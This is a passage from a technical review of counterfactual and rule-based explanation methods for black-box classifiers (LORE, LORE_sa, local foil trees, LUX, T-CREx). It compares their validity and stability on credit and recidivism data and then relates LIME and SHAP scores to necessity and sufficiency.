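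same(z) = [b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

opposite(z) = [b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

A square bracket is worth 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The distance d runs from 0 to 1 and combines two kinds of feature. If h of the m features are categorical, such as job type, then

d(x, z) = (h/m) · (share of categorical features that differ) + ((m − h)/m) · (normalised Euclidean distance over the numerical features)

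For a rejected applicant, the second search gives every approved record a score of at least 1 and every refused record a score below 1. It therefore ranks any approval above any refusal, and ranks closer approvals higher. In our loan example all three features are categorical, so d is the share of them that differ from the applicant's. Her own record scores 0. A record that differs only in her giving up her job scores 2/3, one that only adds collateral scores 5/3, and one that adds both collateral and a guarantor scores 4/3.

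LORE merges the two sets, 1,000 records in all by default, and fits an ordinary decision tree to the black box's decisions on them.

The last term in each score keeps the searches from returning copies of the applicant, but it can also lead to a tree that misclassifies her. The only refused record one change away from hers is an applicant with no job, no collateral and no guarantor. The approved records one change away both have a job. If the searches returned only these top-scoring records, the tree could separate them by asking only whether the applicant has a steady job. Our applicant has one, so the tree would classify her as approved, although the black box refused her. Mutation makes it unlikely that the searches would return only these records, but the 2018 algorithm doesn't guarantee that the tree agrees with the black box about the person whose decision it explains.

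Researchers also disagree about how local the neighbours are, and plots of single examples can't settle this. Guidotti and colleagues plotted the neighbours for a random forest with two features, and the genetic search gave a much denser set near the boundary than uniform random sampling did. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) has a similar plot for another example, where LORE's neighbours look noisy and scattered around the input.

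One argument against relying on counterfactuals alone concerned the choice of distance measure. Guidotti and colleagues tried several on credit data and found no considerable difference. An applicant had to change 1.9 conditions on average with one measure and 1.8 with another. The researchers suggest that the tree reduces the effect of the measure because it turns individual records into general patterns. But two measures could give the same average while recommending different changes to the same person.

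### The 22-year-old clerk

The paper's worked example is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application the black box denies. The clerk's path through the local tree gives the factual rule "age 25 or under, clerk, income 900 or less, so deny". Four other paths end in the opposite decision:

| Path to "grant" | Conditions the clerk violates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| age 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | income | 1 |
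| age above 17 and up to 25, another job | job | 1 |
| age above 25, income 1,500 or less, another job | age, job | 2 |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE counts the violated conditions on each path and keeps every path with the lowest count. Two paths remain here, so the clerk learns that either an income above 900 or another job would reverse the decision. The 2018 text misprints the outcome of both rules as "deny", but LORE takes counterfactual rules only from paths to the opposite class. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues print "grant" in the 2019 journal version, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, and change the third path to require a car instead of another job. The clerk has no car, so the count is still two.

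This count ignores the size of a change. A rule that required an income above 90,000 would also have one violated condition, so it would tie with the two chosen rules. The distance d affects which neighbours train the tree but is not used to choose among the paths.

Each surviving rule describes a region, which is more informative than the single point that Wachter's method returns. The clerk can see that, at least according to the tree, any income above 900 is enough for clerks aged 25 or under.

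LORE can also turn a rule into a counterfactual point. It finds the conditions that the person violates, moves each of those values just past the nearest threshold, and leaves the rest unchanged. The first rule gives a 22-year-old clerk with an income slightly above 900, and the second gives a 22-year-old in another job with an income of 800.

The tree will always grant both loans, but the black box might not. A tree places its threshold between the incomes of the denied and the granted neighbours in its training set. If the black box's real threshold is 950, it will still deny a clerk who earns 901. This kind of error is most likely for points just past the tree's threshold, and in the 2018 experiments the tree and the black box gave different results for many of them.

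### How often the tree agreed with the black box

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets. Adult has 48,842 records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. COMPAS has more than 10,000 defendants, whom the researchers divided into high and lower risk of reoffending. German Credit has 1,000 borrowers rated as good or bad. On each dataset they trained a random forest (100 decision trees that vote), a support vector machine (SVM, which draws a curved boundary between the classes), and a neural network. They then explained the models' decisions on the 20% of records held back from training.

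Two main measures describe how well LORE's local tree agrees with the black box. Fidelity compares their decisions on the generated neighbours, and the hit rate is the share of explained people for whom both give the same decision. Averaged over all datasets and models, fidelity was 0.993 and the hit rate was 0.962.

The first figure is less impressive than it seems because it measures fidelity on the same records used to train the tree. The hit rate is a fairer test. By that measure, the tree mispredicted the black box's decision for about one person in 26, so the "factual" rule explained a decision that the black box had not made.

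The genetic search improved fidelity more than it improved the hit rate. Guidotti and colleagues also trained trees on the 100 nearest records from the held-back data, which gave a fidelity of 0.855 and a hit rate of 0.924. When they added random records and duplicated some to balance the two decisions, fidelity rose to 0.965 and the hit rate to 0.968, slightly above LORE's. They nevertheless conclude that LORE outperformed all the alternatives.

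Against LIME, the hit rates were:

| Black box | German Credit (LORE / LIME) | COMPAS (LORE / LIME) | Adult (LORE / LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
| SVM | 1.000 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

LORE did better in six of the nine cases, including all three random forests. Its advantage on random forests is perhaps unsurprising, since their decision boundaries consist of the same kind of steps as a single tree's. LIME did clearly better on the neural network for Adult. The comparison favored LIME in one respect, because the researchers tried LIME explanations of two to ten features and used the best score. The 2019 version repeats all these figures exactly but describes a 70/30 split of the data instead of 80/20, so one of the two descriptions is probably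 wrong.

More recent evidence also favours trees over linear surrogates in most cases. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, used both inside LIME to explain a neural network on eight datasets. They measured the share of the variation in the network's outputs near an input that each surrogate reproduced. Plain trees scored higher on six datasets, with the largest gap on California house prices (0.89 against 0.30). The linear surrogate scored much higher on the other two, with 0.89 against 0.56 on diabetes data and 0.87 against 0.51 on house prices in Ames, Iowa. A tree is therefore a reasonable default, but someone who wants its rules may have to accept a less accurate approximation of the black box.

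Bouyahia and Kalogeratos recommend a neural decision tree, a hybrid that replaces each sharp split with a gradual one. It beat the plain tree on all eight datasets, and they argue that users can still trace a path through it and extract rules. However, a gradual split has no exact point at which the answer changes, and LORE's counterfactuals depend on such points. Researchers still use plain local trees to produce contrastive rules, for example in *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations.

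### LORE's rules and Anchors' rules

*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper by largely the same team, shows what LIME, Anchors and LORE return for one German Credit applicant. LIME gives the largest weight, 0.11, to the length of the loan, and smaller weights to four other features. The conditions in the Anchors rule are a "critical" credit history and a loan of at most 18 months. LORE's rule also includes the critical history, but its other conditions are the amount of credit, home ownership and the absence of other debtors. According to LORE's counterfactuals, the decision would change if the amount were on the other side of 836, or if the applicant had paid back all earlier credit.

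The companion paper prints the factual rule with an amount of 836 or less, but both LORE papers print it with an amount above 836. Readers therefore can't tell from the papers whether this applicant should have asked for more money or less.

Unlike Anchors, LORE doesn't set a minimum precision. It also gets the thresholds for numerical features from the tree, whereas Anchors has to divide those features into intervals beforehand. But Anchors builds its rule from the input's values and decision, so its hit rate is always 100%.

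The 2018 paper describes the precision of LORE and Anchors as very similar. The 2019 version reports that Anchors is more precise, but that LORE's rules cover more of the people in the test data. More precise rules usually cover fewer cases. The precision figures come from generated neighbours, so they don't measure how reliable a rule is for real applicants.

The researchers also ran each method ten times on the same person and compared the resulting rules using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features that two rules share by the number that appear in either. For example, a rule that uses age, job and income and one that uses only age and job have a coefficient of 2/3. LORE was more stable in all nine combinations of dataset and black box. Its lead was largest for the SVM on German Credit (0.82 against 0.32), but in two cases it was only 0.01.

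LORE's scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, so someone who asked for an explanation twice would often have received somewhat different reasons. This is a serious defect for a lender, since neither the applicant nor the model has changed between requests.

A rule is also only as readable as its features. Bodria and colleagues print a LORE rule for the Adult data that contains the condition "Race > 0.86". Someone had converted the categories to numbers before training, and the tree split those numbers as if they were measurements.

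### Local foil trees

The 2018 version of LORE handles only two outcomes, so it is always clear which alternative the person asking has in mind. With three or more outcomes, "why this decision?" is ambiguous. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, calls the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. Most of the researchers it covers think that every why-question has a foil, even if the person asking doesn't mention it.

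*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018), which appeared within weeks of the LORE paper, bases its tree on this distinction. The user names a foil, or the program takes the second most likely class. The program then samples or generates records, gives more weight to those near the input, as LIME does, and trains a tree to separate the foil from all other classes. Next it finds the leaf that contains the input (the fact-leaf) and the leaf predicting the foil that is the fewest questions away (the foil-leaf). Finally, it removes the questions that both paths share, merges conditions on the same feature, and presents the rest as the explanation.

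This procedure gives a shorter answer than LORE does for the clerk's tree. The clerk's leaf and the leaf for incomes above 900 are the two answers to the same question, so they are one question apart. The leaf for another job is three questions away, even though the clerk fails only one of its conditions. A foil tree would therefore return only "income above 900".

It would also drop the conditions on age and job, since the two paths share them. This could mislead the clerk, because in the 2019 version of the tree, a clerk over 25 without a car needs an income above 1,500. If the clerk reaches an income of 950 only after turning 26, the tree still predicts a refusal. LORE's rule includes the age limit, so a careful reader could anticipate this.

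Because the tree learns to recognise the foil, swapping fact and foil requires a new tree and can produce different conditions. Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate their method with a dialogue in which the system classifies an iris as *setosa* and the user asks why it isn't *versicolor*. The system answers that for *versicolor* the petal width should be 0.8 cm or less and the sepal width more than 3.3 cm. This answer seems to be the wrong way round. In the Iris dataset, every *setosa* has petals at most 0.6 cm wide and every *versicolor* has petals at least 1 cm wide, so a flower that met these conditions would still be a *setosa*.

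Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on iris, diabetes and heart disease data, with four types of black box on each. Explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees' fidelity was 0.93. This figure isn't comparable with LORE's 0.993 because they measured it on separate test data. For three of the four diabetes models, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil and so gave no explanation.

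"Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees" also points out that the closest foil-leaf may contain only a few records or misclassify many of them. It suggests a search that would accept a longer explanation to reach a more accurate leaf, but does not yet implement it. LORE has the same weakness because it counts violated conditions without considering how reliable each leaf is.

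## Do tree-based methods show their counterfactuals and meet the usual requirements?

In the 2020 edition of their review, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines complained that the LORE paper did not show its counterfactuals and that the method missed other requirements. The first complaint is too strong, because the paper does print some counterfactuals, though very few. The second is fair. LORE's most serious failure is in validity, which has no column in the review's main table. Only about 59% of LORE's counterfactual points reversed the black box's decision in the 2018 experiments.

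### The counterfactuals in the LORE paper

Guidotti and colleagues print one explanation of a real record, that of the German Credit applicant from the previous section, with two counterfactual rules.

They also give an example from COMPAS, a dataset on defendants. The model rates a defendant as high risk because he is 39 or younger, African-American and a repeat offender. The rating would change if he were over 40 or Native American. It is unclear whether LORE produced this explanation. The team introduces it as one that "we may have", and the two age conditions leave out a defendant who is exactly 40. The team reused the example in a later paper but changed "Native-American" to "Caucasian".

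The other examples are invented loan applicants, such as the 22-year-old clerk, so the paper shows LORE's counterfactuals for only one real person, and only as rules. It doesn't list counterfactual points for real people, with each record before and after the change. Verma and his co-authors may have been looking for such a list, since they describe the methods of the time as returning a modified record. The list would be useful because a reader with the full record can judge how large the change is and whether anyone like that exists. This is hard to do from a rule that mentions two features out of twenty.

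The LORE paper at least measures how well its counterfactuals work, while some other papers in the review only show a couple of example records.

### LORE's row in the review's table

Verma and his co-authors compare 29 methods in their main table. They class LORE as a method that works on any model and needs only to query it. On the properties of the counterfactuals themselves, LORE does as follows (the last column is a count of the table's rows):

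| Property | LORE | Methods that have it, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Several counterfactuals per person | yes | 8 |
| Sparsity | yes, by changing the fewest conditions in the tree | 18 |
| Closeness to the data | no | 11 |
| Causal relations | no | 3 |
| Feature preferences (actionability) | no | 10 |

LORE lacks three of the five properties, but so do eleven other methods, including Wachter's original one and DiCE. Only one of the 29 methods combines closeness to the data, causal relations and feature preferences. LORE was therefore fairly typical of its time, and its missing properties are weak evidence of whether a tree is a good way to combine reasons with counterfactuals.

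The race example shows the practical effect of having no feature preferences. Guidotti and colleagues point out in a footnote that people can't lower their age or change their race or gender, and that one could extend the count of violated conditions to take this into account. The 2018 algorithm doesn't include this extension.

Whether the race counterfactual is a mistake depends on who reads it. The defendant can't act on it, but a judge or an auditor would want to see it because it is evidence that the model treats people differently by race. Verma et al. make the same point about legally sensitive features, although they also hold that a recommended counterfactual should never change one. LORE gives everyone the same list and does not separate the counterfactuals that serve as advice from those that serve as evidence.

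### How often LORE's counterfactuals worked

The review defines validity and notes that most papers report it, but leaves it out of its main table. Guidotti and colleagues measured something very close, which they call c-hit. They build a counterfactual point from a counterfactual rule and check whether the black box gives it the decision that the tree predicts.

They also used the F1 score to measure how well the rules hold on the generated neighbours that the rules cover. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The table gives averages for LORE and for trees trained on simpler sets of neighbours, taken over three datasets and three kinds of black box.

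| Training records for the tree | Agreement on the person | Agreement on the counterfactual point (c-hit) | F1, factual rules | F1, counterfactual rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE's genetic search | 0.962 | 0.588 | 0.959 | 0.756 |
| 100 nearest real records | 0.924 | 0.349 | 0.894 | 0.583 |
| Nearest plus random records | 0.946 | 0.494 | 0.920 | 0.712 |
| The same, reduced to a selected subset | 0.916 | 0.501 | 0.870 | 0.708 |
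| The same, balanced by duplication | 0.968 | 0.491 | 0.953 | 0.733 |

The genetic search helps more here than it did for factual rules. LORE's counterfactual instances changed the decision almost ten percentage points more often than those from balanced random neighbours. Someone who made exactly the recommended change would still have had about a 40% chance of getting the same decision. Guidotti and colleagues don't explain why c-hit is so much lower than the other scores.

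C-hit differs from validity only for the roughly 4% of people whose original decision the tree gets wrong. The tree's "opposite" decision is then the one they already have, so a counterfactual can count as a success when the decision hasn't changed. This affects too few people to alter the conclusion.

In a joint explanation of this kind, the factual rule is usually right about the black box, but the counterfactual is often wrong. Both look equally reliable because they come from the same tree, so an applicant has no way to know that she should trust the rule more.

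### Why a change can satisfy the tree and fail on the black box

Suppose a black box adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to five times her years in her job, and approves totals of 50 or more. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has been in her job for one year scores 35. With the same time in her job, she would need an income of $45,000 to be approved.

Now suppose the tree's training records have incomes spread evenly from $20,000 to $60,000 and between zero and four years of employment, and that the tree can split only once. The best split is at an income of $40,000. The resulting rule, "income above $40,000, so approve", is right for 87.5% of the records it covers.

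LORE, however, would place the counterfactual point just past the threshold, where the rule is least reliable. At an income slightly above $40,000, the black box approves only the half of applicants who have been in their jobs for about two years or more. Our applicant would score just over 45 and be refused again.

The example shows the same pattern as LORE's results, in which the counterfactual rules did better than the points at their edges. A deeper tree would also split on employment and follow the true boundary more closely. But each split still uses only one feature, so the tree approximates a sloping boundary with a staircase, and some points just past a step will fall on the wrong side of the true boundary.

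One remedy is to move the point further into the region. At $45,000 the black box approves three quarters of the people in the example, and at $50,000 it approves all of them. But someone with four years in her job needed only $30,000, so the safer target of $50,000 is $20,000 higher than necessary for her. Validity and proximity conflict here because the tree doesn't locate the boundary exactly.

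A remedy that takes less computation is to query the black box with each counterfactual point and withhold any that don't get the intended prediction. This adds only one query per point to the thousands the method has already made.

### Merged trees and unchangeable features

Guidotti and six co-authors adopted this check in LORE_sa, a revised method that they describe in *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models*. The letters stand for "stable and actionable". LORE_sa works like this:

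1. Generate five separate neighbourhoods of 1,000 records with the genetic search.
2. Fit a decision tree to each.
3. Merge the five trees into one, and start again if the merged tree gets the person's own decision wrong.
4. Read off the factual rule and the counterfactual rules, dropping any counterfactual rule that breaks constraints set by the user, such as "sex stays the same".
5. Build counterfactual points and return only those for which the black box changes its decision.

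Step 3 fixes a fault in the original method, which could explain a decision the black box hadn't made. Step 5 ensures that every point the new method returns is valid. But this step checks only points, so the applicant may still receive the rule that produced a failed point. The paper doesn't report how many points failed the check, so there is no figure to compare with LORE's 0.588.

The printed examples are much better than in 2018. They include a defendant, two handwritten digits, a newsgroup post and a medical record. The defendant is a 20-year-old African-American man whom a neural network rates as high risk. Without constraints, some of his counterfactuals change his age, sex or race. With those features held constant, his counterfactuals have either fewer prior arrests or more days between the screening and the arrest.

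He can't act on either suggestion, because he can't reduce his number of prior arrests or change when a past arrest happened. LORE_sa lets the user specify that a feature may not decrease, which would have excluded the first suggestion, but the researchers didn't apply this constraint to prior arrests. Actionability therefore depends on the list of constraints, which has to be written by someone who understands the features.

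On the Adult income data, constraining LORE_sa to keep age, race, sex, native country and marital status fixed reduced the average number of counterfactual rules per person from 2.9 to 1.8. It also increased the average number of changes per rule from 1.3 to 2.2. This is still fewer than the 3.8 changes of SOC, a method that finds counterfactuals by optimisation and doesn't use a tree.

The paper also measures two other requirements, closeness to the person and closeness to real records. The counterfactual points were at an average distance of 0.093 from the person, between SOC (0.170) and a brute-force search (0.056). Their average distance to the nearest real record was 0.026, lower than for SOC (0.166) or the brute-force search (0.067). So LORE_sa's suggestions require somewhat larger changes than the minimum but lead to more ordinary profiles, which seems a reasonable trade-off. The method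 ignores causal relations, and Guidotti and his co-authors acknowledge that the generated records may not respect correlations such as the one between age and education.

LORE_sa's explanations are clearly more stable than LORE's. When the researchers asked for five explanations of the same record, the largest difference between them fell from 0.259 with LORE to 0.107 with LORE_sa. Most of this improvement seems to come from using several neighbourhoods, although the researchers credit the merging of the trees. A variant that trains one new tree on all five neighbourhoods, using the five trees' answers instead of merging the trees, also scored 0.107. On a second test, which compares the explanations of similar people, LORE_sa did only slightly better than this variant, scoring 0.073 against 0.083.

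Merging may also have made the factual rules less reliable. Their average precision was 0.772, compared with 0.993 for LORE and 0.998 for the variant without merging, but a rule covered 74% of the neighbours instead of 49%. An applicant who wants a reason for her refusal would probably prefer a precise rule to a broad one. The 0.772 average is hard to interpret because LORE_sa's precision is at least 0.96 on each of the three datasets in an appendix. Either the rules are far worse on the other datasets or the two tables conflict.

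LORE_sa is also slow. An explanation took more than five minutes on average, which is acceptable for a court case but not for a lender with thousands of applicants a day.

### Branches with no real records behind them

LORE and LORE_sa train their trees on synthetic records. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, argue that this produces "phantom branches", paths through the tree that no real record follows. A counterfactual from such a branch might require a 22-year-old to have thirty years of work experience. The black box might still approve the loan, so checking validity doesn't catch the problem.

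On 46 synthetic datasets with 4 to 49 features, the share of LORE's branches that no test record reached ranged from 7% to 32% and tended to rise with the number of features. For LUX, the share never exceeded 4% and was zero on every dataset with 12 or more features. An unreached branch may still describe real but unusual people who are missing from the sample, but the test data provide no evidence that such people exist.

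LUX avoids phantom branches by training its tree mainly on real records. It starts with the records from each class that are nearest to the person, extends the set across the decision boundary, and adds any dense cluster of records that overlaps with the set. It generates new records only where the black box is uncertain, and moves them in the direction of falling SHAP values, which is assumed to lead toward the boundary.

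LUX also uses SHAP to choose the tree's questions. An ordinary tree picks the split with the highest information gain, which measures how much better the two resulting groups separate the decisions. LUX picks the split with the highest value of

Gain(feature, threshold) × Imp(feature)

where Imp is the feature's average absolute SHAP score. A question about an important feature can therefore beat a slightly more informative question about an unimportant one. This brings the feature attribution into the tree itself, so the rule tends to mention the features that a SHAP chart would rank highly. LUX can also ask about two features at once, for example whether x₂ is less than x₁ + 12.36. A question like this could match the sloping boundary in the income example exactly, where an ordinary tree needs a staircase.

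To find a counterfactual, LUX searches the branches that end in a different decision and returns either the nearest record or the nearest medoid, the most central record of a branch. If the record is real, the person can be sure that at least one such case exists.

LUX's counterfactuals are real records, so they are probably more plausible than LORE's but less sparse. The nearest approved customer may differ from the applicant in every feature, whereas LORE's point differs only in the features that the rule requires. Bobek and Nalepa don't measure this disadvantage. A lender would also need to consider the privacy of the customer whose record it discloses.

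They also don't report how many of LUX's counterfactual examples are valid. Their table of "counterfactual fidelity" gives an F1 score for the whole tree, including the parts that lead to the person's original decision. On German Credit, the scores are 0.85 for LUX and 0.83 for LORE. LUX did better on most of the 57 datasets, but for four of them the table gives LORE a score of 0.81 with no variation, which looks more like a default value than a measurement. A branch needs only a majority of records with the other decision, so its nearest record could have the same decision as the applicant. This would be easy to check, because the black box has already classified all the records.

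Bobek and Nalepa mainly show counterfactuals as arrows plotted on synthetic data with features called x₁ and x₂. They also asked 19 people with basic knowledge of data science to predict the model's output from LUX's explanations and to adjust a counterfactual so that they would be more certain of it. Twelve saw pictures of the tree and seven saw only text, but the two groups' results did not differ significantly. Participants said that meaningful feature names and a real situation, such as a loan, would have made the explanations much easier to follow.

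### Rules with a minimum accuracy

Another approach is to set a standard that a counterfactual rule must meet before anyone sees it. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, do this with a method called T-CREx. They fit one tree to the black box's answers on a whole dataset of real records, so the surrogate is global. Every node of the tree defines a region, and T-CREx keeps a region as a candidate rule if it passes two tests:

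- Feasibility: it contains at least a minimum share of the real records (2% in the main experiments).
- Accuracy: the black box gives the desired decision to at least a minimum share of those records (90% or 99%).

For each person, T-CREx then selects the rule R with the lowest cost, where

cost(x, R) = number of features that x must change − feasibility of R

Feasibility is at most 1, so it mostly breaks ties between rules that need the same number of changes. A "metarule" describes the group of people for whom a given rule is the best choice. Once the program has worked out all the metarules, it can explain a decision just by looking up the person's group.

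Bewley and colleagues print their rules in full for two real datasets. In one example from the Adult data, the model predicts a low income for an unmarried 45-year-old who has no degree and works 35 hours a week. It would probably predict a high income if this person were married and had at least a bachelor's degree, as long as they stayed between 40 and 51 years old and worked no more than 40 hours a week. For someone aged 55, the rule also requires working at least 41 hours a week.

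This format separates what must change from what must stay the same, which is what our loan applicant needed to know about her job. LORE's rules also contain this information, but she would have to compare each condition with her own record to find it.

In the diabetes example, twelve of the 23 people whom the model classified as diabetic received the rule "glucose at most 139.5 and age at most 30.5". Most of those over 30 already had low enough glucose, so they could satisfy the rule only by becoming younger. T-CREx has no actionability constraints. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect that such constraints could be added without major changes. T-CREx also doesn't consider causal relations.

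T-CREx was compared with LORE and two other rule-based methods on nine datasets. The 99% version had the most accurate rules on eight of them, measured on real records not used to build the rules. The 90% version had the most feasible rules on all nine. Both versions required smaller changes than LORE on seven datasets, although T-CREx doesn't try to minimise distance. Most rules from each method required changing only one or two features. The 90% version took about four seconds in total to explain every test case in all nine datasets.

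A rule with 90% accuracy doesn't necessarily give the applicant a 90% chance of success, because the accuracy describes people who already satisfy the rule, and she may differ from them in ways the rule doesn't mention. For the lender who approves anyone with (job AND collateral) OR guarantor, the rule "collateral, so approve" is at least 95% accurate if 95% of people with collateral also have steady jobs. T-CREx could then accept the rule at the 90% threshold, but an applicant with no job and no guarantor who followed it would certainly be refused. Here too, a final query to the black box would reveal the problem.

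T-CREx also leaves half of Research Challenge 1 unanswered. A metarule identifies the people who should receive the same advice, but doesn't explain why the black box refused them. One could probably get a factual rule by searching the same tree for accurate regions of refusals that contain the applicant, but Bewley and colleagues don't do this.

### The four methods compared

These experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, but whenever a tree stands in for another model, its counterfactuals still need to be checked against that model. The table compares the four methods on the usual requirements. "No figure" means the paper doesn't report a measurement.

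| | LORE | LORE_sa | LUX | T-CREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a factual rule | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Counterfactuals in print | rules for one real applicant | rules for a defendant, images, text and a medical record | mostly plots of synthetic data | rules for income and diabetes data |
| Validity of points | 0.588 | checks each point; no figure for failures | no figure | no figure; rules must be 90% or 99% accurate |
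| Proximity | no figure | average distance 0.093 | picks the nearest record; no figure | closer than LORE on 7 of 9 datasets |
| Sparsity | 1.8 changed conditions (German Credit) | 1.1 to 1.5 changes; 1.3 to 2.3 with constraints | no figure | usually 1 or 2 changes |
| Closeness to the data | no figure | average distance 0.026 to a real record | at most 4% phantom branches | each rule covers at least 2% of the data |
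| Actionability | no | yes, if the user supplies constraints | no | no |
| Causal relations | no | no | no | no |
| Several options per person | all tied rules | 1.4 to 3.5 rules on average | one nearest example | one best rule |

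## Do the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest change the decision?

Changing the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest often doesn't change the decision. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), many lenders explain refusals by scoring the applicant's features with SHAP or LIME and listing the top few in a letter. In the paper's tests on two credit datasets, more than three quarters of these lists contained no feature that would have reversed the refusal if the applicant had changed only that feature.

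Whether this is a fault in the scores depends on what they are supposed to measure. Mothilal and Tan try to settle what they should measure with a theory of causation that covers both scores and counterfactuals.

### Actual causes and but-for causes

The theory is Joseph Halpern's account of actual causality, which concerns the causes of one particular event and not the effect a factor has in general. Here the event is the model's decision and the candidate causes are the input's feature values. A feature value, or a set of them, is an actual cause of the decision if it meets three conditions:

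1. The input has that value, and the model made that decision.
2. One can set some of the other features to values, real or hypothetical, so that the decision stands with the original value and changes with a different one.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause meets the second condition without any change to the other features, so the features that change in a minimal counterfactual are a but-for cause.

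Mothilal and Tan illustrate the difference with a model that approves when 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ is at least 0.5, where each feature is 0 or 1. Someone with all three features scores 0.6. Losing x₁ would lower the score to 0.2, so x₁ is a but-for cause of the approval. Losing x₂ would lower it only to 0.5, which still meets the threshold, so x₂ is not a but-for cause. But x₂ is still an actual cause, because losing it would reverse the approval if x₃ were also absent. Hitchcock treats the two rocks and the bottle the same way.

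A but-for cause was needed for the decision, but it may not be enough to guarantee it. An ideal explanation, in this framework, is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision and always contains an actual cause of it. For our applicant, the anchor "no collateral and no guarantor" is such a set. Mothilal and Tan expect ideal explanations to be rare in realistic models, so they measure necessity and sufficiency by degree:

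α = Pr(xⱼ = a is a cause of y* | xⱼ = a, y = y*)

β = Pr(y = y* | xⱼ ← a)

Here a is the person's value of feature j, y* is the decision she received, and the arrow means that we set the feature to a, regardless of its previous value. The probabilities are taken over a set of contexts, which are the other inputs one is willing to consider. For counterfactuals, α simplifies to the share of changes to feature j alone that reverse this person's decision. β is the share of contexts in which the decision stays the same when feature j is fixed at a.

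The applicant's scores below are calculated with the lender's eight inputs equally likely. The LIME and SHAP scores measure contributions to the refusal, and the LIME scores come from the unweighted fit.

| Fact about the applicant | α | β | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady job | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/12 |
| no collateral | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 7/24 |
| no guarantor | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/12 |

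### How closely LIME and SHAP follow sufficiency

Mothilal and Tan link counterfactual methods to α because those methods look for changes that reverse the decision. They link LIME and SHAP to β because both average over many values of the other features. The table gives this some support, since LIME, SHAP and β all rank the missing guarantor above the missing collateral, while α ranks them equally.

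The second link is loose, though, because LIME estimates the β of the person's own value minus the β of the alternative. The result is 3/4 − 0 for the guarantor and 1/4 − 1/2 for the job. It can differ greatly from the β of the person's own value. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants and ignores eye colour, blue eyes have a β of 0.9 but a LIME coefficient of zero.

LIME's contexts also depend on the width of its neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood around our applicant shrinks, her LIME coefficients approach her α scores, so LIME can come close to measuring necessity instead.

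SHAP mixes sufficiency and necessity. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) proves that the quantity v(S) in the Shapley formula is the sufficiency of the set S. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount of sufficiency it adds to a random set of other features. Of the 7/24 for missing collateral, only 1/24 comes from collateral joining first, which compares its own β with the overall refusal rate. Another 4/24 comes from collateral joining last, when every other feature is fixed at the applicant's value. That term measures necessity because it depends on whether changing collateral alone reverses the decision.

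Watson and colleagues define necessity differently, as the share of people with a given decision who have the feature value in question. All three possible refused applicants lack a guarantor, but only two lack collateral, so the scores are 1 for the missing guarantor and 2/3 for the missing collateral. Their score shows whether anyone could be refused without that feature value, while α shows whether this applicant could have been.

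### A large weight and a small one

The two measures can differ sharply even in a model with two features. Mothilal and Tan use a model that approves when 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, with both features between 0 and 1. Someone at (1, 1) scores 0.55 and is approved. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 brings the score to 0.496, and lowering x₂ to 0.49 brings it to 0.499. Either change alone reverses the decision, although x₁ has four and a half times the weight of x₂.

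If both features are spread evenly over their range, we can calculate α and β exactly. Mothilal and Tan obtained the LIME and SHAP scores below.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| α | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| β | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, one median record as background | 1.0 | 0.0 |

LIME's ratio is almost five to one, close to the ratios for the weights and β. The ratio for α is less than two to one, because half of all possible values of x₂ would reverse the approval. A reader who saw only the LIME scores would probably underestimate how easily a change in x₂ could reverse the decision.

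The last row is stranger because it gives x₂ no importance. The median record has a value of about 0.5 for x₂, which is just enough for approval when x₁ is 1, so SHAP attributes the whole approval to x₁. If the median record had 0.49 for both features, each would get a score of 0.5. Mothilal and Tan also used a median record as SHAP's background in the experiments below, to save time, and they acknowledge that this may have put SHAP at a disadvantage.

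### Tests on three datasets

They took 200 random people from each of three datasets, Adult, LendingClub and German Credit, and ranked the features of every person with LIME and SHAP. Then they used two counterfactual methods, DiCE and their own version of Wachter's, to test the first-, second- and third-ranked features. They asked for between one and eight counterfactuals per person and computed two figures:

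- Necessity: the share of the requested counterfactuals that the method found, each valid and different from the others, when it could change only the feature being tested.
- Sufficiency: the share it found when it could change every feature, minus the share it found when the tested feature had to stay fixed.

On German Credit, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together altered the decision almost every time. Adult showed a similar but weaker pattern. The comparison is rather unfair, because it compares changing one top feature with changing 17 others, or five in Adult. When the researchers let the top three change together, necessity rose but usually stayed below 100%.

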